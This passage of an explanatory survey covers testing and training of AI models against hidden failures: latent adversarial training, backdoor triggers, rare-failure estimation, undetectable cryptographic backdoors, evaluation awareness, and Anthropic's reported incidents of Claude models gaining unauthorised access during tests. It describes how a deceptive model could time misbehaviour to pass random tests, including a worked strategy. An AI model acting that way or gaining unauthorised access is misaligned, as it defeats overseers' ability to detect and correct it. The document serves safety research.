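Activations can change gradually, so the gradient is a better guide for attacking them than for choosing tokens. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) attacks activations because of the computation needed to search over tokens, and proposes a version of the method that needs less computation. Casper and colleagues don't expect real attackers to have access to a model's activations, but they hope that a model trained against these attacks will also resist real inputs that nobody anticipated.

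### Tests on failures missing from training

To test this, Casper and colleagues planted triggers in an image classifier, a text classifier and the language model Llama 2 7B. They then trained each model further on data without the triggers, using one of three methods: adversarial changes to the input, adversarial changes to the activations, or random changes to the activations. For text, the adversary altered the input by shifting its embeddings.

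The researchers then tested the image classifier on the planted triggers and on 18 kinds of attack that were absent from its training. Because making a network more robust often reduces its ordinary accuracy, they compared the best combinations of the two that each method achieved, measured as the area under a curve. Training against attacks on the activations improved this area by 68% more than training against attacks on the input did, both for the new kinds of attack and for triggers that were small patches. For triggers that were natural features of the image, the advantage was only 1.5%. Most of the networks trained against altered inputs became more vulnerable to the new attacks than they were before that training.

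The advantage was also small for text. The researchers trained a classifier on Redwood's data on injuries in stories and tested it on examples that people had written to fool Redwood's classifiers. The advantage was 1.1% for these examples and 1.0% for the planted triggers.

The results for Llama were inconsistent across two experiments with the same planted triggers but different training data. Attacks on the activations removed the triggers better than attacks on the embeddings in one experiment and worse in the other. Each of the three methods strengthened the model's response to a trigger in some runs, even though no example in this round of training contained a trigger.

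Casper and colleagues found latent adversarial training less predictable and harder to set up than adversarial training on inputs, because the results depend on which layer the adversary attacks. They tried several layers and kept the one that gave good accuracy and robustness. Input attacks involve no choice of layer, so the comparison may somewhat favour latent adversarial training.

### Aiming at a known kind of failure

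The adversary in these experiments tried to cause any error at all. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, gave it a specific target. Each of their training examples for resisting harmful requests consists of a prompt x, a harmless reply y and a harmful reply ỹ. The adversary looks for the change that makes the harmful reply most likely:

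min over δ of L(g(f(x) + δ), ỹ)

Training then makes the harmless reply more likely and the harmful one less likely while the change is in place. The adversary changes only the prompt's activations, usually at four layers spread through the network, with a separate size limit for each layer. The researchers also train the model on ordinary conversations to preserve its general ability.

The table shows how often attacks succeeded against Llama 3 8B. The last column combines attacks on the activations with attacks on the embeddings.

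| Measure | Original model | Refusal training | Refusal training with internal attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct harmful request | 8.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Prompt refined by another model | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| Forced compliant opening | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| Optimised string (AutoPrompt) | 15.1% | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| Optimised string (GCG) | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| Many examples of compliance, with GCG | 16.5% | 3.3% | 0.0% |
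| Score on a broad knowledge test | 63.8% | 63.9% | 61.3% |

Training on the internal attacks thus protected the model against several kinds of real prompt, though the model lost a little general knowledge. The table doesn't separate the effects of attacking the activations and attacking the embeddings, but the researchers tested them separately on Llama 2 and found that combining them gave the most robust model on average. The combination also needed over 700 times fewer passes through the network than a method that trains on strings optimised by GCG.

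The language model that judged the replies sometimes counted failed attacks as successes, so the true success rates may be lower. But the researchers found prompts that still worked when they tested the model by hand.

Sheshadri and colleagues also tried to remove triggers from five models that other researchers had trained to give harmful replies when a prompt contained a keyword. A separate model scored the replies, giving safer ones higher scores. The table gives the scores for two of these models before further training, after ordinary training to prefer harmless replies, and after the same training with internal attacks.

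| Model and prompts | Before | Ordinary training | With internal attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model, with keyword | −7.0 | −1.3 | 2.8 |
| First model, without keyword | 1.5 | 4.1 | 3.9 |
| Second model, with keyword | −4.6 | −4.3 | 0.0 |
| Second model, without keyword | 3.4 | 3.9 | 3.9 |

Neither kind of training used the keywords. But the researchers knew roughly what the keywords made the models do, and they needed this knowledge to give the adversary a target. The experiment is therefore weaker evidence about triggers for behaviour that developers haven't thought of. When the researchers compared adversaries with and without a target on harmful requests, the one without a target gave similar protection against some attacks but much worse protection against others.

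Sheshadri and colleagues hoped the method would remove the parts of a network responsible for unwanted behaviour. To test how thoroughly it removes knowledge, they trained models to forget potentially dangerous facts about biology and cybersecurity, then retrained each on two examples, up to 20 times. On average, this recovered 74.7% of the lost performance in models that had learned to forget without internal attacks, and 59.9% in models trained with them. Internal attacks made the knowledge harder to recover, but much of it evidently remained.

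Researchers have since applied the method to other problems. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) uses it to stop models from leaking private information. In *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* (2026), the adversary pushes a model to agree with statements that describe undesirable personality traits, so the training needs no examples of harmful requests. Sheshadri and colleagues used only models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, and the three models in the privacy study are about the same size, so these experiments are weak evidence of how well the method would work on the largest models.

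### Internal states that no prompt can produce

An adversary that changes activations may put the network into a state that it would never reach in use. Researchers can steer a model by changing its activations to shift its behaviour in a chosen direction. In *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) proved, under assumptions they consider realistic, that almost surely no prompt can reproduce the resulting internal state, and they illustrated this on three language models. The result is plausible because prompts are made of separate tokens and can produce only certain combinations of activations, while steering can change activations by any amount.

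A successful attack on the activations is therefore poor evidence that some prompt would cause the same failure, and Mishra and colleagues warn against treating it as evidence of one. But the theorem doesn't rule out such a prompt, since different internal states can lead to the same output.

Unreachable states are less of a problem in training. If the adversary could create every internal state that real inputs produce, along with many that they don't, a model that behaved well in all of these states would also behave well on every real input. The extra states would only make the test stricter. Casper makes a similar argument in the talk *Generalized Adversarial Training and Testing*, where he compares such attacks to the safety margin in construction. Engineers may design a building to withstand five times the greatest load they expect.

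The comparison works only if the artificial states are harder versions of the real ones. A building that can bear five times its normal load can also bear the normal load, but a model can resist every small change to its activations on ordinary prompts and still fail on an unusual prompt that changes them much more, as in the password example with a weight of 1.5. Experiments are therefore needed to check whether the protection extends to real inputs. It did for Llama 3, but much less clearly for the text classifier.

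### How much freedom should the adversary have?

If the adversary can change anything inside the network, it can make even a perfectly safe model fail. Jermyn's example is a model that should never output the word "kill". By changing the last layer enough, the adversary can make the model output the word, whatever it computed earlier. Training can't prevent this, and the model learns nothing useful from training on such failures.

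Jermyn suggests keeping the adversary away from the last few layers, letting it change only perhaps a tenth of the activations in a layer, and limiting the size of each change. Developers would easily notice if the adversary had too much freedom, because the model would always fail. They could start with tight limits and relax them as the model becomes more robust.

Limits that are too tight are harder to notice, because the model then passes the test. A commenter on Jermyn's proposal pointed out that a trigger might work through a single activation that becomes very large. An adversary that can change each activation only slightly would miss it. The commenter suggested limiting the total change instead, so that the adversary could make one large change or many small ones. The usual limit on the Euclidean length of the change does this. With a limit of 6, the adversary can change one activation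 by 6 or 36 activations by 1 each.

Nobody seems to have a principled way to choose the limit. Sheshadri and colleagues tried several values in each experiment. The privacy study used a limit of 2 with 8 attack steps, while *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) used a limit of 6 with 16 steps when it tested latent adversarial training for comparison. The same limit can also allow a relatively larger change in one network than in another, because their activations may differ in scale.

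Even a well-chosen limit can produce both false alarms and misses. Commenters on *some thoughts about deceptive mesaoptimization* noted that a safe model may need to predict what a hostile opponent would do. A small internal change might turn this ability into hostile behaviour, so the adversary would find a fault in a model that has none. A dangerous model might recognise its trigger through a calculation so convoluted that only very large internal changes would set it off.

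### Training against the measure

Developers can't directly observe whether a model would always behave acceptably, so they have to train it against a measure, such as the overseer's estimate in Hubinger's penalty or the loss under internal attacks. The model may then learn to satisfy the measure without always behaving acceptably. In the password example, training could move the check for the password to a layer that the adversary isn't allowed to change. The loss under attack would fall to a safe level, but the password would still work. Repeated training might in this way leave only the failures that the measure can't detect.

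Hubinger replies that this is an overfitting problem as long as the model isn't deceptive. A non-deceptive model might exploit a flaw in the measure without trying to fool it, just as a classifier can learn a quirk of its training images. Developers can then look for the problem with checks they didn't use in training. A deceptive model, which behaves well in order to pass, would have a reason to defeat those checks too.

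The reply therefore depends on starting early. Hubinger accepts that his procedure may fail on a sufficiently bad model, as long as it prevents training from producing one. Jermyn thinks latent adversarial training can't make a model safe once it has become thoroughly deceptive. He suspects that early deception would rely on a fairly simple internal switch between good and bad behaviour, which an adversary could find and flip before the model learned to hide it.

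A commenter questioned whether deception would develop so gradually in more capable models, and suggested strengthening the adversary as the model improves. Jermyn agreed that his proposal depends on this assumption. Overfitting also makes the assumption harder to check, because a model that has learned to satisfy a flawed measure could become deceptive without any change in its score.

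## How much does a search that finds nothing tell us?

After several rounds of searching and training, an adversary may stop finding failures. This may be because few remain or because it has been searching in the wrong places. Random testing is the easiest case to interpret, because a run of tests without a failure limits how often the model can be failing.

### What random tests can show

Suppose a model fails on a share p of inputs. It passes all n independent random tests with probability (1 − p)^n, which is about 5% if p = 3/n. At any higher failure rate, the tests would reveal at least one failure more than 95% of the time. Zero failures in n tests therefore give a 95% upper bound of about 3/n on the failure rate. After a million tests without a failure, the bound is about 3 in a million.

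Even a rate that low could mean 300 failures in 100 million uses. If a single failure could be catastrophic, developers need to know the chance of at least one in deployment. To calculate it, they have to assume something about the failure rate before testing. A uniform prior treats every rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After n tests without a failure, the chance of at least one failure in m uses is then

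m / (m + n + 1)

After a million successful tests, this gives the following chances:

| Uses in deployment | At least one failure | At least two failures |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1% | 0.01% |
| 1,000,000 | 50% | 25% |
| 100,000,000 | 99% | 98% |

Random testing is therefore reassuring when deployment is much smaller than the test. If developers can survive a first failure and only a second would be disastrous, the risk of disaster is much lower for a small deployment but barely lower for a large one.

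These chances depend heavily on the prior, whereas the 3/n bound doesn't need one. Suppose a developer initially gives a 50% probability to a failure rate of exactly zero and spreads the rest evenly over all other rates. After a million successful tests, the chance of any failure in 100 million uses is then about one in a million instead of 99%. For language models, a rate of exactly zero is hard to believe, because Jones and colleagues found that many requests a model normally refuses have a small chance of getting a harmful reply.

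Random tests also give limited protection against a model that misbehaves on purpose. Suppose a model faces n tests and then m real uses, can't tell them apart, and aims to pass every test and then misbehave at least once in deployment. Its best strategy is to misbehave at random, at a rate that makes the chance of at least one failure in deployment m/(m + n). With a million tests and 100 million uses, it would have about a 95% chance of passing every test and a 99% chance of misbehaving in deployment. A model that can tell tests from real use could avoid the roughly 5% risk of failing a test.

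### When tests and use differ

All of these calculations assume that tests and deployment draw inputs independently from the same distribution. If a developer writes 10,000 prompts and rewords each one 100 times, the million tests may provide little more evidence than the original 10,000. The calculations also assume that the judge recognises every failure. If it misses half of them, the upper bound doubles to 6/n.

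If a distribution shift makes no input more than k times as common in deployment as in testing, the failure rate can be at most k times as high, so the bound weakens to 3k/n. But k can be enormous. Suppose the cheese is away from the corner in one test maze in ten million and in half of all deployment mazes. Then k is 5 million, and after a million tests the bound is 1,500%, which rules nothing out. A mouse that always runs to the corner would have about a 90% chance of passing all million tests, but would fail in half of all deployment mazes.

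### Why an adversary's empty search gives no such bound

An adversary chooses inputs because they seem likely to cause failures, not because users are likely to send them. Its attempts aren't a sample of real use, so the 3/n bound doesn't apply to them, however many there are.

A successful attack proves that a failure exists but doesn't show how often it occurs. The ring adversary nearly always beat the undefended KataGo, although such rings seldom appear in normal play. Jones and colleagues point out that a search that optimises for failures can find some too rare to come up in practice. It can also miss failures by varying the wrong part of the input or by converging on a poor solution.

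How much an empty search shows depends on how likely the same search would have been to succeed if there were something to find. Suppose developers initially give a probability r to the model having a certain fault, and the search finds such a fault with probability d. After an empty search, the probability that the model has the fault is

r × (1 − d) / (1 − r × d)

When auditing agents looked for a planted hidden goal, a single agent had a 13% chance of finding it, and many agents working in parallel had a 42% chance. If the probability that a fault exists is 50% before the search, finding nothing lowers it only to 47% for the single agent and to 37% for the parallel agents. A search with a 99% chance of finding an existing fault would lower it to 1%. Developers can estimate a search's chance of finding a fault by planting faults, but natural faults may be harder to find.

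Anthropic's search of its own records for security incidents illustrates the problem. In July 2026 the company disclosed three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems during cybersecurity tests. It had found them by scanning about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which it believed a model could have reached the internet. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the scan left out a set of transcripts from other tests with internet access, and one of those transcripts contained a fourth incident.

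The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan selected 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. It found the four known incidents again and no others that were as severe. Finding all four is evidence that the review can detect incidents of this kind. It is weaker evidence that the review would detect other kinds, because all four occurred in tests built by the same outside partner.

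### Ever rarer failures

Paul Christiano argued in 2018 that testers should expect to miss some failures however hard they search. Suppose it takes 2^N seconds to find the Nth failure. A year of searching, about 32 million seconds, is enough to find the 24th. If users together encounter a million times as many situations as the testers did, they will encounter failures up to the 44th. Christiano considered something like this inevitable because the world is far more complex than any training procedure.

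On this assumption, a long period without new failures is also weak evidence that none remain. The 24th failure appears after about 17 million seconds and the 25th after about 34 million, so a search that reaches 33 million seconds will have found nothing new for nearly half its length, even though infinitely many failures remain.

The remaining failures matter less if they are also very unlikely in use. Suppose the search tries one random input per second, so the Nth failure has a probability of about 2^−N per input. Once developers fix the first 24 failures, the rest have a combined probability of about one in 17 million. A thousand uses would almost certainly produce none of them, while 100 million would produce about six. People deliberately trying to break the system would find them sooner.

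The figure of 2^N is an illustration, and nobody has measured how quickly failures become harder to find in a real model. The repeated discovery of new attacks on KataGo fits the argument but doesn't establish the rate. In response to the problem, Christiano proposed making the adversary's task easier, as in relaxed adversarial training. A commenter replied that even if this allowed an adversary to find every way the model could fail, it would be very hard to know that none had been missed.

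### Forecasting from near misses

A test that records only whether the model failed ignores near misses. A model that refuses two requests might have a one in ten chance of complying with the first on another try, and a one in a billion chance of complying with the second. Jones and colleagues call this chance a request's elicitation probability and base their forecasts of rare failures on the highest values they measure.

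The forecasts rely on a regularity in how these values grow. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one request in n exceeds. Each time n grows tenfold, −log Q(n) shrinks by about the same factor. In the following made-up example, that factor is two thirds:

| Requests | Highest probability expected | −log₁₀ of it | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 6 | Measured |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 4 | Measured |
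| 10,000 | 1 in 460 | 2.67 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1 in 60 | 1.78 | Forecast |

Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, predicts such a pattern under fairly general conditions. The researchers transformed the probabilities so that the pattern would be linear, then fitted a straight line to the ten riskiest requests.

To test the method, they had a language model write 100,000 requests for instructions on making each of 19 dangerous substances. They then used samples of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but some missed by much more, and the average error was about fiftyfold. The forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the requests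 instead of only the riskiest.

Most of these tests measured the probability of one exact harmful sentence, which takes little computation. In a smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers sampled at least 100 replies to each request and looked for a keyword indicating useful instructions. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted when the highest elicitation probability would exceed one half.

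Many small risks can also add up. If each of 100,000 requests has a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing a harmful reply, the chance of at least one such reply is 63%. Jones and colleagues likewise found that the total risk could be high even when no single request was very risky.

The method assumes that later requests come from the same distribution as the tested ones, so it doesn't cover people who adapt their requests to the model's replies. With only ten data points, the forecast is sensitive to chance, and the sample may be too small to show the pattern among the riskiest requests. The method would probably miss a failure that depends on a secret password, because requests without the password would give no sign that the model was close to failing. The largest deployments in the experiments were small enough to test directly, but a forecast for billions of requests would have to extend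 the line much further, and researchers couldn't easily check it.

### Turning a search into an estimate

Importance sampling can turn the results of an adversarial search into a failure rate. The adversary draws inputs from a distribution in which failures are common, and each failure then counts less if the adversary made that input more likely than it is in real use:

estimated failure rate = average over the adversary's inputs of [ F(x) × p(x)/q(x) ]

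Here F(x) is 1 if the model fails on input x and 0 otherwise, p(x) is the probability of x in real use, and q(x) is the probability that the adversary draws x.

Suppose a model fails only on prompts containing a certain word, which appears in one real prompt in a million. An adversary puts the word into half of its prompts and otherwise writes them like real ones. Of 1,000 prompts, 500 contain the word and 400 of those cause failures. Each failure counts as 0.000001/0.5, or 0.000002, so the estimated failure rate is 400 × 0.000002/1,000, or 8 in 10 million. Random testing would need over a million prompts on average to find one such failure.

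Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested this approach on language models with one, two or four layers. The inputs were random strings of tokens, such as English words or fragments of computer code. The rare event was the model ranking one particular token as the most likely to come next. To get reference values, they ran about 4.3 billion inputs through each model for each of eight input distributions, and selected tokens with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Each estimation method was allowed only 65,536 runs of the model, so random sampling would almost always have found nothing.

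Wu and Hilton used gradients to find inputs that made the chosen token more likely. One method treated every position in the input separately and worked better on the smaller models. Another allowed for combinations of tokens and worked better on the larger ones.

Importance sampling requires p(x), the probability of each input in real use. Wu and Hilton could calculate it because they had defined the input distribution, but nobody has an exact formula for what people will type into a chatbot. The method also fails if the search misses the inputs that cause most of the failures. If the search finds no failures, the estimate is zero, even though the true rate may not be.

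### Estimating a failure nobody has found

We can sometimes estimate the probability of an output without finding an input that produces it. Wu and Hilton consider a program that turns its input into a scrambled string of 256 bits, called a SHA-256 hash. Nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a chosen hash, but the hashes behave as if they were random, so each has a probability of about 1 in 2^256.

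Wu and Hilton tried to apply similar reasoning to a network's activations. Their method, quadratic logit decomposition, records the activations just before the final step for many random inputs. It splits each set of activations into two uncorrelated parts, then combines every first part with every second part, so 1,000 real inputs give a million artificial combinations. It then counts how many of these would produce the rare output.

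Suppose a failure requires two internal signals to be high at once, and each is high for one input in 1,000. A test of 1,000 inputs may contain no case where both are high, but pairing every value of the first signal with every value of the second gives a million combinations, one of which will have both high. The resulting estimate of one in a million is correct if the signals are independent. The true rate could be as high as one in 1,000 if they tend to be high together, or zero if they never are. The method ensures that the signals are uncorrelated, but uncorrelated signals can still be dependent.

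This method did better than random sampling but worse than importance sampling. Wu and Hilton still considered it worth developing because developers could use it to train a model to have a lower estimated failure rate. Doing this with importance sampling amounts to ordinary adversarial training, since it requires inputs on which the model fails. An estimate from activations could in principle let developers make a failure less likely before anyone had found an input that causes it.

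### Why the best estimator depends on the cost of errors

Wu and Hilton scored the methods with a formula that penalises underestimates more than overestimates. The score for an estimate e of a true probability t was

t/e − ln(t/e) − 1

where lower is better. If the true probability is one in 10 million, an estimate ten times too low scores 6.7 and one ten times too high scores 1.4. Penalising underestimates more makes sense for dangerous failures, but an estimate of zero gets an infinite score. Wu and Hilton avoided this by first adjusting each method's estimates to fit the true probabilities, which nobody would know in a real application. Their results were much the same with a second score that treats overestimates and underestimates alike.

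In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) repeated the comparison with a score that stays finite when an estimate is zero and lets the user choose how much more to penalise underestimates than overestimates. Without the adjustment, both importance sampling methods often estimated zero for the rarest tokens. Quadratic logit decomposition avoided this but tended to overestimate, most strongly for the rarest tokens.

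Parulekar and Liu also introduced a method that estimates the probability of a rare output in stages. It starts with artificial activations that resemble those from ordinary inputs, and scores each by how close it is to producing the output. It keeps those that score above a threshold, makes slightly altered copies of them, and repeats this with higher thresholds until the output occurs. If one in ten passes each of seven thresholds, the estimated probability is 0.1^7, or one in 10 million.

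When overestimates and underestimates were penalised about equally, the new method was the most accurate on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied with quadratic logit decomposition on the two-layer model. When underestimates were penalised much more, quadratic logit decomposition scored better because its errors were usually overestimates. A developer deciding whether a catastrophic failure is rare enough might therefore prefer quadratic logit decomposition, while one with limited time to investigate false alarms might prefer the new method.

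None of these estimates is a certificate. The new method relies on a simplified description of the network's activations, and some of the activations it generates may not correspond to any possible text. For some tokens, its estimates were far too low because the description fitted the extreme activations poorly. The reference values were also uncertain. An event with a probability of one in a billion would occur only about four times in 4.3 billion inputs, so chance alone gives its measured frequency a typical error of about 48%.

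The experiments also used tiny models and single-token outputs, but the failures that worry developers usually involve whole replies or long series of actions. According to Parulekar and Liu, Rico Angell and colleagues have extended importance sampling to whole replies. They change a model's activations to make harmful replies more common, then correct the estimate for that change. This takes far fewer samples than random sampling, but it estimates the risk for a given prompt and doesn't show which prompts people will write.

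### How METR weighed Anthropic's evidence

For the most capable models, developers have to combine several kinds of incomplete evidence. In August, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) gave a "low" rating to the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. The company's previous rating was "very low", according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the document.

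Anthropic considers it very unlikely that its models have severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has discovered. It gives four arguments, based on experience with its earlier models, experience with adversarially designed training processes, the way it trained the current models, and its tests of their alignment. It says each argument alone makes such misalignment only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Together they can support a stronger conclusion, but only if they are unlikely to be wrong for the same reason. Anthropic lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than it believes, which would weaken every argument that relies on their behaviour in tests.

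For misalignment that appears only in certain contexts, Anthropic instead claims that the expected harm is low. It can support this claim without having found every case, but it has to estimate how harmful the undiscovered ones could be. Anthropic concedes that some may be harder to find and more harmful than it expects.

METR, which evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities and behaviour, assessed this reasoning in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk was low as of July 2026, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training were strong. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that its methods would have detected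 a higher risk.

Their doubt about detection corresponds to a low value of d in the formula for an empty search. If Anthropic's methods would probably have missed serious misalignment, their failure to find it should lower the estimated risk very little. Limited capability is a separate reason to expect little harm, because a misaligned model may be unable to cause a catastrophe even if its misalignment goes undetected. That reason weakens as models become more capable.

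Jurkovic and colleagues thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, because of examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version of its report. Their review was relatively lightweight and relied only on the internal version of the report, so they did not test the models or the monitoring. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but removed nothing, and METR did not change its conclusions during Anthropic's pre-publication checks.

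## Are there failures that no search over inputs could find?

An adversary that searches over inputs can reveal a failure only by producing an input that causes it. Some inputs are easy to recognise but extremely hard to produce, so a model could in principle have a trigger that no tester could supply. Hubinger gave several examples in 2019 involving a deceptive model, which behaves well in training and checks for a sign that training is over.

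### Triggers that are hard to produce

Hubinger's main example uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number from a public factoring contest. It is the product of two large primes. Anyone who has the primes can check them with a single multiplication, but finding them is much harder. Even for a number as small as 8,051, someone who tries the primes in order has to test 23 of them before finding that it equals 83 × 97. For RSA-2048, this search is hopeless. A model that misbehaves only when its input contains the factors of RSA-2048 would pass every test that people can currently construct, but it could start to fail in deployment if someone published the factors.

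Another example is a model that misbehaves only when the year is 2030. A tester can easily write a false date into a prompt, but the model might respond only to stronger evidence, such as news reports from that year, which are harder to fake convincingly. A third model misbehaves only when it sees a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. RSA-2048 certainly has factors, but in 2019 nobody knew whether a proof of the Riemann hypothesis existed, so a tester couldn't even have shown that some input would set off this trigger.

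In relaxed adversarial training, the adversary can describe an input that nobody can produce, but the overseer then has to estimate how the model would behave on it without running the model.

### What has happened to the examples

Some of these conditions are now easy to meet. On 19 September 2026, the security researcher Stephen Weis factored RSA-896, a 270-digit number from the same contest, with Claude's help. This was the second factoring record in 16 days, according to *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026). A tester in 2019 could not have set off a trigger that required the factors of RSA-896, but today anyone can copy them into a prompt from Weis's *RSA-896* (2026).

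RSA-2048 itself has not been cracked, and Ivezic considers it still out of reach of non-quantum computers. In late November, Germany's cybersecurity agency was reviewing a claim that someone had cracked it, but Paganini (2026), in *BSI Reviews Unproven RSA-2048 Cracking Claim*, found no public evidence that anyone had.

On 20 November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), several independent programs confirmed the proof within a day. The proof is too long for an ordinary prompt, but a tester can give an agent the files and a program to check them.

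A trigger can thus be impossible to produce in one year and trivial a few years later. This gives testers no head start, because users can supply the proof as soon as testers can. A model triggered by the proof might have begun to misbehave on the day the proof was released. Testers also have to guess which condition to try. They would think of the Riemann hypothesis because Hubinger wrote about it, but the trigger could be any of countless other events.

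### Flaws that are provably hidden

Hubinger's triggers are hard to produce because of gaps in what people know. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues prove that someone who controls training can create such a gap on purpose. In their example, a bank pays a company to train a classifier that approves or rejects loan applications. The company plants a flaw and keeps a secret key. With the key, it can work out a slight change to any application, perhaps in the last digits of the loan amount, that gets the application approved.

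The first theorem concerns a tester who can submit inputs and see the outputs. The company can make a flawed version of any classifier such that an efficient tester, even with access to both versions, has only a negligible chance of finding an input on which they differ. "Efficient" means that the tester's computing time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. An adversary in adversarial training is a tester of this kind, so it would find nothing to train on. Even if the company showed the tester some of the altered applications, the tester couldn't use them to make a new one.

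The theorem assumes that secure digital signatures exist. These are schemes in which only the holder of a secret key can sign a message, but anyone can check the signature. Much of computer security relies on this assumption.

Goldwasser and colleagues also prove that a flaw can be undetectable even to a tester who can inspect the whole network and its training data. These proofs cover only two simple kinds of network built on randomly chosen features. One proof assumes that certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, are hard to solve. The other assumes that it is hard to find a large group of mutually connected points hidden in a random graph. The results don't cover large language models trained in the usual way.

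Flaws of this second kind also limit what certificates can do. Suppose that a training method produces networks without adversarial examples, and that someone can hide a flaw in these networks so well that no efficient program can detect it. The flaw gives every input an adversarial example close by, so a correct certifier can't certify the flawed network on any input. If the certifier is efficient, it must also nearly always fail on the sound networks, because otherwise it could be used to detect the flaw. So where an efficient certifier does work on the sound networks, nobody can hide this kind of flaw in them.

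Further training may not help either, because the signature-based flaws can survive it. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest defences that don't depend on detecting the flaw. The bank could require proof that the company followed an agreed training procedure, using random numbers the company didn't choose. It could also add random noise to every application before classifying it, to mask the slight change that activates the flaw. But the bank has to know roughly how large that change is, and a company that knows about the noise can plan for it.

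### Why ordinary training is different

These theorems apply only when someone holds a key and can alter the network or choose the random numbers used in training. Ordinary training involves no such person. The network learns its behaviour from examples, which limits the triggers it can acquire.

Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers an attacker who can only add mislabelled examples to the training data. The paper proves that this attacker can't teach a model to react to a trigger that is too hard for any efficient program to learn from labelled examples. Suppose the attacker needs 10,000 examples, some with the trigger and some without. The trained model is then a program that can tell whether an input contains the trigger. A defender who has 10,000 examples labelled in the same way can repeat the training and obtain an equally good program.

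Kaneko's experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters fitted the theorem. They used two triggers that depended on a secret key. When the trigger was easier to learn, the attacker's success and the defender's ability to reconstruct the trigger both rose with the number of examples. Both stayed at chance when the trigger was cryptographically hard to learn.

However, the defender needs examples of the trigger, and a tester looking for an unknown trigger has none. With RSA-2048, a single example would reveal the factors, but nobody can produce one. For the same reason, no training set could teach a model this trigger by example. The model would have to invent the check itself, using its general knowledge of arithmetic, and would need some reason to wait until the trigger appeared. An accidental trigger of this kind therefore seems very unlikely. The remaining worry is a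 capable model that reasons about how to avoid being caught.

### Models that recognise tests

Such a model may not need a secret number. Tests often differ from real use in obvious ways, such as tidy wording or an implausible situation. A model that can notice these differences, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness, can behave well when it seems to be under test and badly otherwise.

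In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues had nine leading models sort 1,000 transcripts into tests and real use. They scored each model by AUC, which here is the probability that it rates a random test as more test-like than a random real conversation. Guessing would give 0.5. The best scores were 0.83 overall and 0.95 for transcripts of agents at work. The best model still did worse than a simple human baseline, according to *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026).

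Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, repeated the exercise with 12 models and 746 transcripts. They asked each model up to five questions about a transcript, such as whether someone would use the answer or only score it. The AUC ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each did better than the same company's older ones. The study did not include the strongest models of late 2026, which may do better still. The researchers treat these figures as an upper limit on what a model would notice without being asked. This assumes that the models answered honestly, because a model that hid its ability would score too low.

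Tests are less informative, but still useful, when a model can partly distinguish them from real conversations. Suppose a model correctly recognises 80% of tests but also mistakes 25% of real conversations for tests. Suppose also that it misbehaves only when it thinks a conversation is real, and then 1 time in 1,000. It will misbehave in 2 of every 10,000 tests and 7.5 of every 10,000 real conversations, so testing understates the failure rate almost fourfold. If it recognised 99.9% of tests, testing would understate the rate 750-fold. In the limiting case, where the model misbehaves only when it sees the factors of RSA-2048, it never fails a test.

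### Awareness that models don't express

Some models' output includes statements that they are being tested. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced such statements in 20% of cases early in training and 80% by the end. In 2026 an outside evaluator declined to judge one leading model's alignment because its output mentioned being tested so often that the results seemed unreliable.

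A model may detect that it is being tested without saying so in its reply. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, looked for signs of this awareness in the activations of six open models. They reused 16 pairs of prompts from an earlier study. In each pair, one prompt stated that the model was talking to a real user and the other that it was talking to an AI evaluator. They averaged the difference in activations across the pairs to get a direction, then scored other prompts by how far their activations lay along it. At the best layer, this score separated real chats from questions in an honesty test with an AUC above 0.7 in every model. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's replies to the honesty test contained no sign that it suspected a test.

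The score may partly reflect style, since test questions are also worded differently from chats. The score hardly predicted which replies would mention a test. But when the researchers pushed the activations of several models towards the "evaluator" side, the models mentioned being tested more often, so the direction is related to awareness of being tested. Two of the models already showed the distinction before they were trained to act as assistants.

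### Does awareness change behaviour?

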